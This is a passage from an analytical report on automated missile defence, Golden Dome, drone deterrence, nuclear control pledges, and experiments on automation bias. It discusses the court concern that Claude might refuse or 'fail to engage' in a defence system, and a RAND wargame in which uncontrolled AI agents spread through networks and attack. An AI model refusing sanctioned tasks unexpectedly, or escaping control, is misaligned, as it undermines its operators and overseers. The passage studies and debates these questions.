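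The defences may have kept the resulting wars smaller, even though they did not prevent attacks. Cooper says shared air defences were the main reason Iran's salvos did far less damage than it intended. He also calls them one of the best investments in deterrence, but his figures show only that they limited damage. The best example for this explanation is again April 2024, when Israel suffered so little harm that it could respond with one small strike, and the exchange stopped there. Reiter's reading of the Iranian attack on a well-defended American base in 2025 also supports this explanation.

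The effect did not last. Israel replied to the October 2024 attack with a much larger strike, then started a war in June 2025, and the United States and Israel started another in 2026. Good missile defences may have made those decisions easier, as predicted by the theory that such defences make their owners bolder, but both governments had other reasons, including Iran's nuclear programme.

All of these explanations rely on attacks that happened, but a deterred attack leaves no record. Governments also put their defences where they expect to be attacked. Suppose an attacker considers 100 raids, 50 on important bases and 50 on minor ones. Without defences, it would carry out 40 of the raids on important bases and ten of those on minor ones. The defender then protects the important bases, which deters half of those 40 raids. The record will show 20 attacks on defended bases and ten on undefended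 ones. An observer might conclude that defences are useless or even attract attacks, although they prevented 20.

To get around this, researchers would need to compare an attacker's plans before and after a defence arrived, or read the attacker's internal records. Isolating the effect of automation would be even harder, because an attacker can count how many of its missiles land but cannot see which mode a battery is in. A fall in attacks may also have causes other than deterrence. Park notes that Iran fired at a lower rate after the fighting resumed than before the ceasefire, but by then American forces had carried out hundreds of strikes on its missile stores and drone units.

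The attacker's choice of other targets and methods is better evidence. According to Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, Iran responded to the 2026 attack by throttling traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. It did so partly by merely threatening to lay mines, which Patriot cannot intercept.

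## What governments are automating and what they promise about human control

Governments ordered the defences used in the missile wars of the past three years long before those wars began. They plan to automate more tasks in the next generation, and officials have described these plans in speeches, contracts and court filings. Such statements are good evidence of what a government intends but poor evidence that its systems will work. A government that wants to deter an attack also has a reason to exaggerate how good its defences are.

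### What Golden Dome is meant to stop

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome shield in January 2025 to deter and defend against any foreign aerial attack on the United States and to guarantee the country's ability to retaliate. Officials argue that the United States built interceptors only for small attacks while Russia and China were developing faster and more manoeuvrable missiles. *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) describes a plan to combine satellites that track missiles worldwide, several kinds of interceptor, and a command system that connects them.

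Officials have promised very different levels of protection. In April 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of an "impenetrable shield". In September General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said that the first stage would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* dates this stage to 2028 and the full system to 2035. The article suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing GMD interceptors in Alaska, with Patriot and THAAD batteries and extra protection for Washington and the headquarters of the nuclear forces.

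The modest version makes more sense as deterrence by denial. To be deterred from firing a few missiles at Washington, an enemy only has to believe that they would probably fail, which is a far lower standard than stopping the whole Russian arsenal. A president who expected to survive such an attack would also be under less pressure to launch on warning. But Russia and China have to plan for the 2035 version and whatever follows it.

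The programme's cost estimate rose by $10 billion to $185 billion in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that this did not reflect "what we're building". He may be right, but by October he had not disclosed the 2028 design, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sixfold gap comes from counting more years and how much from pricing a larger system.

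### Who decides when the machine takes over

On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that in peacetime people could approve everything the command system does, but that the system could become increasingly automated as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that he did not say who would set the level of automation.

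If only the president can switch the system to automatic mode, the change may come too late. A commander could act faster, but that would be predelegation, and Guetlein did not say what conditions would apply. Software could act fastest, perhaps by counting the missiles in flight, but an enemy that worked out the rule could then trigger automatic mode at will, for example to make the system waste interceptors on decoys.

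Another problem with the peacetime setting is that the first stage is supposed to stop a decapitation strike, which works best as a surprise, when the system would still be waiting for a person's approval. The delay matters less for GMD, which has more time, than for interceptors in orbit. If the American Physical Society panel's estimates scale proportionally, an orbital fleet just large enough to stop ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles by firing immediately could stop only four or five after waiting 30 seconds for approval. To stop all ten, the United States would have to buy more than twice as many interceptors or leave the orbital layer on automatic in peacetime.

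Michael thinks automatic interception in space is low risk. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". That reasoning is reasonable for a warhead falling towards an American city, but less so for a rocket that has just left the ground. In 1995 Russian officers needed about eight minutes to see that the Norwegian research rocket was heading away from Russia. An orbital interceptor has less than three minutes to catch a solid-fuel missile, so it may have to fire before anyone can be sure where the rocket is going, and could destroy another country's satellite launch by mistake.

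Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules written in advance and rehearsed. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, whose sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection with no human involved, under rules tested against thousands of real launches. The system is a good model for warning, but a false siren only sends people to a shelter needlessly, so it is a limited guide to how far to trust similar rules with weapons. Their example of an American failure is more persuasive. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Faster software would not have helped, because the base detected the drones but nobody could establish what they were doing or had the authority to act.

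The Pentagon is also trying to automate identification. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to companies for software that combines radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The alerts should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. They must work with a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or no human at all. Even with a human in the loop, that person would be approving what the software had labelled.

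Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's missile defence forces, told reporters that the network would let commanders use "any sensor, best shooter". An attacker would find it harder to defeat such a defence by destroying one radar, but a false track could reach every battery. Rafferty's task force expects to have only an initial stage of cyber protection in place by the end of 2026.

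Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could also migrate to American forces overseas. Golden Dome's software could then be used in conditions it wasn't designed for, as happened with Patriot's automatic mode, which came from a system built for the edge of space and was later used in skies full of friendly aircraft.

The work is still at an early stage. Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototype orbital interceptors by 2028, and the Pentagon has formed a consortium for the command system. But Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the awards and found neither the rule that connects sensor to interceptor nor a test of it.

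### What Russia and China object to

In May 2025 Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping called the planned US missile shield deeply destabilising in a joint statement. They complained that it rejected the link between offensive and defensive weapons, meaning that a shield can threaten the other side's ability to retaliate after a first strike. China's foreign ministry added that interceptors in orbit would turn space into a battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman at first called the shield a sovereign matter for the United States, but the Russian foreign ministry soon repeated the criticism.

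Russia and China would both like to slow a rival's programme, and both have missile defences of their own, so their statements prove little by themselves. Russian spending is better evidence. In 2018, seven years before Golden Dome existed, Putin unveiled the Poseidon torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile as answers to American missile defence. China's worry about space also has some basis, since the Secretary of the Air Force said for the first time, on the day Guetlein described the slider, that the United States has space control weapons in orbit.

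The objections do not show that the shield already deters, because a Russian planner can prepare for a shield that might work in 2040 and still be confident that Russian missiles would get through in 2028.

### An unmanned zone on NATO's border

Golden Dome is meant to protect American territory from missiles. In Europe and East Asia, the aim of automation is closer to containing a rival's ground or naval forces.

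In January 2026 Thomas Lowin, a German brigadier general at NATO's land headquarters in Turkey, told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag about plans to create a largely unmanned zone along the borders with Russia and Belarus by the end of 2027. Sensors on the ground, in the air and in space would track enemy movements and share the data with all allies. An invader would have to get past drones, armed robots and automated air defences before reaching NATO's soldiers. Lowin said people would remain responsible for any use of weapons.

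The plan is part of a larger effort, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, which General Christopher Donahue, the US Army's commander in Europe, announced in July 2025. It is meant to convince Russia that it could not seize, for example, part of Estonia before NATO's main forces arrived. The sensors may matter as much as the weapons, because a government that sees the same tanks on the same screen as its allies will find it harder to claim that the situation is unclear. But people would still decide whether to fire, so Russia could hope that some allies would hesitate. Automatic firing would remove that hope, but it would also endanger anyone who strayed into the zone.

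A zone of short-range robots on NATO's own side of the border cannot capture territory, which helps assure Russia that NATO does not plan to invade. Donahue undid some of that assurance when he said NATO could take Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, faster than ever before.

Governments have much less in place than the plans describe. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighter jets shot down only a few. Poland and Romania then began deploying Merops, an American system that uses small drones to hunt other drones. These deployments are a useful start, but the eastern border they would have to cover is thousands of kilometres long.

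### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

A Chinese invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water to reach Taiwan. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told a Washington Post columnist in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape", to make the invaders miserable for a month and gain time for everything else.

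Taiwan's defence ministry said in 2025 that it wanted about 50,000 drones within two years. President Lai Ching-te later proposed a special defence budget of about $40 billion to fund many more drones and an integrated air defence network called T-Dome. The opposition, which controlled the legislature, resisted the budget.

All of this is meant to persuade Beijing that it could not win quickly. Whether it does depends heavily on numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 ships try to cross and each drone has an independent 2% chance of stopping a ship:

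| Drones available | Chance that each drone stops its ship | Share of the fleet stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2% | about 10% |
| 3,500 | 2% | about 51% |
| 3,500, with heavy jamming | 0.2% | about 7% |

By Replicator's deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems rather than the thousands it had planned, according to press reports.

Jamming is the best military argument for autonomy here, because a drone that needs a pilot becomes useless when the enemy cuts the link. A drone that can recognise a ship by itself can keep operating, but human control would then disappear where the fighting was worst, and the drone would have to distinguish a troop ship from a ferry without help.

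On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, the highest level of headquarters that directs forces (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the command is meant to address a purchasing system that does not keep pace with technology. Chinese planners might read the announcement as a sign of determination or as an admission that the drones are behind schedule.

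### The missile question put to Anthropic

Much of the AI the Pentagon wants comes from private companies, which may object to some uses. The most serious clash so far involves Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, then asked it to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons.

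In early December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. The two sides disagree about what Amodei answered. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, cites people familiar with the administration who say he replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, in which the missile was intercontinental and Amodei answered, "You could call us and we'd work it out". Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon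 would have to call in real time for an exception.

Anthropic calls this account "patently false". It says every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. People familiar with its position also say it offered an exception for missile defence.

Michael said on a podcast in March 2026 that Anthropic had offered an exception when he described the hypersonic missile, and another when he described a swarm of drones. He turned them down because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Both sides agree, then, that Anthropic offered a missile-defence exception at some point, but they still disagree about whether, in December, using it would have required a phone call. This matters because a call could easily use up 90 seconds, while an exception agreed in advance would cause no delay.

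### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label to deal with sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic the day after formally designating it, and that Michael had written that they were "very close". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern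 about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could extend to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because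 the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

### What a supplier's limits do to a defence

A supplier could disable a defence during a war by interfering with its software. The Pentagon originally claimed that Anthropic might do this, but Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once Claude is running on the military's systems, the company cannot change it, switch it off or see what users ask it, so the ban on autonomous warfare was only a term in a contract.

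A supplier could also train a refusal into the model before delivery. The appeals court majority relied on this possibility. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's view that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Lin describes a mild case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The military uses a separate version and tests each new model before use.

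Such tests should catch common refusals but may miss a rare one. Every copy of the model would share that refusal, making it a common-mode failure, and an enemy that had read the supplier's published policy might try to trigger it. For example, a missile-defence exception clearly covers a missile with nobody on board, but a model trained to avoid autonomous killing might treat the crewed bomber about to launch it differently. This is a guess, and nobody has reported such a case.

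Removing the supplier's limits may not help much if the model makes mistakes. For example, a model that refuses 2% of the engagements it should carry out and gets 10% of the rest wrong handles about 88% correctly. Removing every refusal would raise this to 90%, while halving the errors would raise it to about 93%. There are no public figures for Claude or its competitors in this role, so either problem could be larger. But the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause addresses only refusals, while Anthropic's stated objection was mainly about errors.

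The dispute probably hasn't changed any attacker's calculation yet. Anthropic says the Pentagon has used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyberwarfare, none of which involves firing interceptors. Michael says Google, OpenAI and xAI have accepted his terms. Still, to win in court, the government had to argue publicly that an American defence might not fire when needed. If Golden Dome comes to depend on commercial models, rivals will have reason to study the model suppliers' policies as well as the interceptors.

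### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been much more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over defences. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024.

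American law adds little. The defence authorisation act for 2025 states, as a policy with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has kept this position. In February 2026 a senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human remains in the loop for all decisions on nuclear use, and that no policy under consideration would give the decision to AI.

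Russia has made no comparable pledge, but that does not prove it has automated anything. In most accounts of Perimeter, a crew in a bunker takes the final step, so Russia could probably sign the Lima wording without changing the system.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software used to warn leaders of an attack. The 2022 statement is broader, because "informing" could include early warning, but it does not specify how much human involvement is enough, so an officer who glances at a confidence score and passes it on would count as involved. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, told the Post that having a human in the loop is not enough and that what matters is how far AI will influence that person's decision. China's move towards launching on warning makes this more urgent, since its leaders would have only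 minutes to question the software's warning.

Outsiders cannot verify these promises. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not whether a person approves a launch, and no nuclear power will let inspectors examine its command software. Even an inspector who watched a drill would see only the setting in use that day. The pledges may still help inside a government, because an officer or a member of Congress who objects to an automatic system can cite them.

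The rules allow much more automation in interception. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. It also requires a special review of autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption is for local defence, so it probably would not cover interceptors in orbit. Michael has since said that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk.

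A government has good reason not to promise human approval for every interception. Suppose the defenders have two minutes to fire and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 24 shots, so an attacker who knows this can send 50 missiles. A promise of human control over nuclear weapons reassures a rival that no machine will start a war, but the same promise for interceptors would let an attacker work out how many missiles it needs.

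## Experiments and wargames with people

A promise of human control, or a threat to give it up, works only if people on the other side believe it. Keeping a human in the loop also depends on the officer noticing when the machine is wrong. Real cases are too rare to show how often people believe such threats or catch such mistakes. Researchers have therefore put ordinary citizens, cadets, members of parliament and security professionals into invented crises and recorded what they decided.

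### A nuclear threat run by a computer

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. He publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

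In one version of the scenario, Putin makes the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated version, they also confirm that the system is on. The experiment therefore leaves out the problem of proving that a machine is in control, so a real government would probably gain less from the threat than the experiment suggests.

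In September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version. About 1,060 others took part in February 2024, with a milder wording that no longer stated outright that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British MPs read both versions of the milder wording in random order. Compared with a threat that Putin controlled, the automated threat changed their answers as follows:

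| Question | First public sample (800) | Second public sample (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line? | up 12.3 points | up | no significant change |
| How likely is Russia to use them by mistake if NATO does not cross it? | up more than 13 points | up | no significant change |
| Should British forces help to cross it? | less support | no significant change | support down about nine points |

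In the first sample, the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, between 42% and 47% of people supported crossing it, depending on which version they read.

The results are mixed. The second public sample found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly less willing to defy it, whereas the MPs were less willing to defy it but did not find it more believable. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs amounts to only about ten people, although each MP answered both versions, which makes a small sample more informative.

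*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also reports how participants responded to a vaguer warning, in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. They read this warning before either nuclear threat. On a seven-point scale, the MPs' average opposition to crossing the line was 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the threat that Putin controlled and 3.0 after the automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore raised opposition by about 0.3 points, and automating it added about 0.2. A government that wants to frighten its opponents can get most of this effect by making an explicit threat, without automating its weapons.

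The automated nuclear threat did not make the British public significantly more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament than the threat that Putin controlled. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to do both. They suspect that any open nuclear threat alarms people so much that the method of launching adds little to their alarm. If so, a government that has already decided to make such a threat may think that automating it would do little further diplomatic harm.

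### The gap that hardly moved

These results are puzzling under the threat-and-assurance condition, (qv − qc)L > G, where qv is now the chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line and qc the chance of one if it holds back. In the first public sample, automation raised qv by 12.3 points and qc by slightly more. The gap between them hardly changed, so the threat should not have become more effective, yet opposition to crossing the line grew. This comparison is an inference from the condition, not one that Schwartz and Horowitz make.

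The MPs' answers raise the same puzzle. They put the chance of a strike after a violation at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the computer in control, and the chance of a mistaken strike at 26.3% and 28.2%. The gap between the two risks is 12.2 points with Putin and 10.9 with the computer. That difference is too small to mean much, but it is certainly no reason to be more afraid of crossing when the computer is in control.

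On these estimates, the first threat should deter anyone who thinks a nuclear strike would be more than about eight times as bad as crossing the line would be good. For the automated threat, the figure is about nine. Most people would surely think a nuclear strike on Britain worse than that, so both threats should have deterred nearly everyone. Yet many participants favoured crossing the line. Either they valued defending an ally extremely highly, or they weren't weighing the odds this way.

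Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down without thinking a strike more likely. The first is that an MP might put the chance of a strike at 39% in both cases but be much less sure of that estimate when a computer is in control, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. A strict calculation would use only the estimate, but many people avoid a gamble when they don't know the odds. The second is that MPs may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. This is plausible for politicians, but it does not explain why the first public sample also became more opposed to crossing.

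They also suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage the target to give in. This works only if giving in makes an accident less likely. It might in the Estonia scenario, where the machine is set to detect missiles and strike aircraft, because there is less for the sensors to misread if NATO keeps its aircraft on the ground. Giving in might also end the crisis sooner, after which Russia could switch the system off. The survey had no questions about either possibility.

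Another explanation is that averages hide differences between people. Some participants may have thought that automation mainly made retaliation more certain, and others that it mainly made accidents more likely. If the first group became much more opposed to crossing and the second did not change its mind, opposition would grow even though the average gap stayed the same. In the first public sample, the perceived chance of retaliation accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross, so other causes could explain most of the effect. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could check whether the people whose own gap widened were the ones who backed down.

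The answer affects how dangerous automation would be. A government has a reason to build a reliable system if people back down only when they think the machine can distinguish a violation from compliance. But if they back down because the machine is strange and frightening, an unreliable one may deter them just as well. That would be worse for both sides, because the government could gain influence from a system that is likely to fire by mistake.

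### Following a machine that is wrong

Officers who work with an automated system have to decide whether to trust its output, often within seconds. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how people make that decision, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail in a picture of an aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

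In most rounds, an adviser then gave its answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also randomly decided whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge and then fall as people learn more. This fits Horowitz's theory that governments are most likely to rely too much on a technology when it is new to them. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for well-informed people is based on a small group.

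Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the adviser was sometimes right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds (53%), when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The study is therefore good evidence about when people defer to a machine, but weaker evidence about how often a trained radar operator would accept a wrong label.

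Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched in 14% of cases, compared with 23% for the civilians. Another measure in the paper gives a similar ratio, with 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI 9% of the time.

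Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than people. But they were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to ask for help. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and far more people had used AI by 2025. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of AI training from that of skill at recognising aircraft, though either would be useful in a missile battery.

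The cadets' response to the adviser's description is a more convincing sign of good judgement. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The civilians switched about equally often in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group.

An undergraduate thesis came closer to the problem of nuclear warning. Its 113 participants faced a decision like Petrov's in five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments supposedly made by an AI, which had been reliable in the first four crises for one group but had made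 one glaring mistake for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked reassuring, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a first strike.

| What participants had seen | Share who launched a first strike in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| An AI that had already made one mistake | 9.1% |

The effect is large, but the experiment had only 113 participants. The percentages fit three people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and four out of 44 choosing to strike, so the main finding depends on about eight extra people. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise. No participant received the same advice from a human, so they may simply have trusted an adviser with a good record, whether human or machine. The West Point results make this more likely, because people there followed advice from humans and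 machines at similar rates.

Horowitz and Kahn's study deserves the most weight from a government deciding how much to rely on human checks, because it is large and they registered their predictions in advance. The West Point study tested people closer to the job, but its result remains partly unexplained. The student experiment deserves the least weight, although it addressed the question that matters most for nuclear warning.

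If its figures did hold for trained officers, a human check would still be worth having, since more than two-thirds of the people with a reliable AI refused to follow it into a needless war. But the check would let through more than three times as many mistakes as officers would make without the AI. Requiring two officers to agree would cut the failure rate from 31% to about 10% if their mistakes were independent, but the actual rate would probably be higher because both would be looking at the same screen.

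The student experiment also suggests that letting operators see the machine fail in training could be an easy remedy, but it did not test whether people who had seen a failure would still believe a correct warning. Kahn and colleagues caution that distrusting a good machine can do as much harm as trusting a bad one, and cite the Vincennes as an example. They also mention earlier research in which people made more errors of automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a warning system can therefore make its operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

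### Signals in a fast-moving war

Survey respondents make one decision at a time, but a crisis in a wargame develops over several moves, so a wargame can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conflict involving both people and autonomous systems.

Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve and commitment during the conflict. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. Both findings fit Schelling's example of rocking a boat, although a real opponent could not see a change in the level of autonomy and might not believe an announcement of it.

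RAND also concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, probably because sinking a crewed ship kills people, which makes retaliation more credible, whereas an attacker might expect to get away with destroying a drone. This is a warning for plans to put robots on NATO's border or fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, though it applies mainly to deterrence by punishment. A drone that stops an invasion ship contributes to denial whether or not anyone would retaliate for its loss. The study also suggests that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so an ally need not assume that robots are a first step towards withdrawal.

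The study predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It presents this as an implication for deterrence, not as something that happened in the game. The prediction is plausible because a pause in firing can mean many things, but a single wargame with human players is weak evidence of how software will behave.

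Most wargames about military AI concern fighting rather than deterrence. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles. Such a game can help an army decide what to buy, but it does not show whether the vehicles would deter an enemy from attacking.

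### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a wargame designed more like an experiment. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security took part in two games. They played the fictional Green State, whose ally, Orange State, had a dispute at sea with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups, and only one group knew how advanced Purple's military AI was. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance so that the crisis got worse in each of three rounds.

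In the first round, players picked three responses from a list of 24 that ranged from diplomacy to military pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded. However, players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times among the others, because they expected Purple's systems to notice small moves. Players who did not know chose more medium-strength moves, partly to test what Purple could do.

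In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at a naval base and an airfield in Orange State. In the third, it attacked across the region with conventional weapons, hitting Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The groups now responded differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes, while the others hit back harder with conventional weapons, hoping this would end the fighting. The two groups' ratings of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly.

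Governments have good reasons to hide how their automated systems work, such as protecting them from sabotage, but the game suggests that a rival who cannot tell how they work may probe more in a crisis and strike harder in a war. Secrecy might therefore weaken deterrence.

The evidence for this is weak, however. CSIS made about six main comparisons between the groups, and only the one about conventional escalation was statistically significant. If AI knowledge made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six would still pass the usual 5% test about a quarter of the time. The result may be real, but another team would need to replicate it before anyone relied on it.

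The comparisons that found no difference are just as hard to interpret. With about 15 players in each group, a test would more often miss than detect an increase from 30% to 60% in the share choosing a tough response. CSIS nevertheless treats the results as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. The game could not test that view, because Purple had AI in both groups and only Green's knowledge of it varied. CSIS recommends further games that include a rival with no AI.

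The players' discussions may be more valuable than the statistics. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would make its algorithms worse, because their recommendations would then rely on old data. Others wanted to confuse or disable the systems that advised Purple's leaders, to slow the war down and give people time to think. But an attack on those systems might also look like the start of a nuclear first strike. CSIS warns that blinding an adversary could set off an automatic retaliation system like the Soviet Dead Hand. Trying to defeat an automated defence carries the same risk if its radars also warn of nuclear attack.

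### When nobody knows who attacked

Players in these games at least knew which country they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players did not have this certainty. RAND ran it four times, in two-hour sessions designed for 10 to 16 people, who played senior officials advising the American president.

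The exercise begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States that the government cannot trace. A week later in the scenario, investigators conclude that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread through digital networks worldwide and are damaging economies and armed forces, and nobody knows their goals.

Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Retaliation makes sense only against someone who ordered the attack or could stop it. If officials think there is a 70% chance that China is responsible and retaliate against it, they accept a 30% chance of starting a war with a country that did nothing. If they wait for proof and China was responsible, its leaders may conclude that they can attack without being punished.

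This is a more extreme form of the problem of orders and malfunctions, because the victim has to work out both whose machine it was and whether somebody gave an order. An attacker could exploit this doubt by making its own operation look like the work of a runaway AI.

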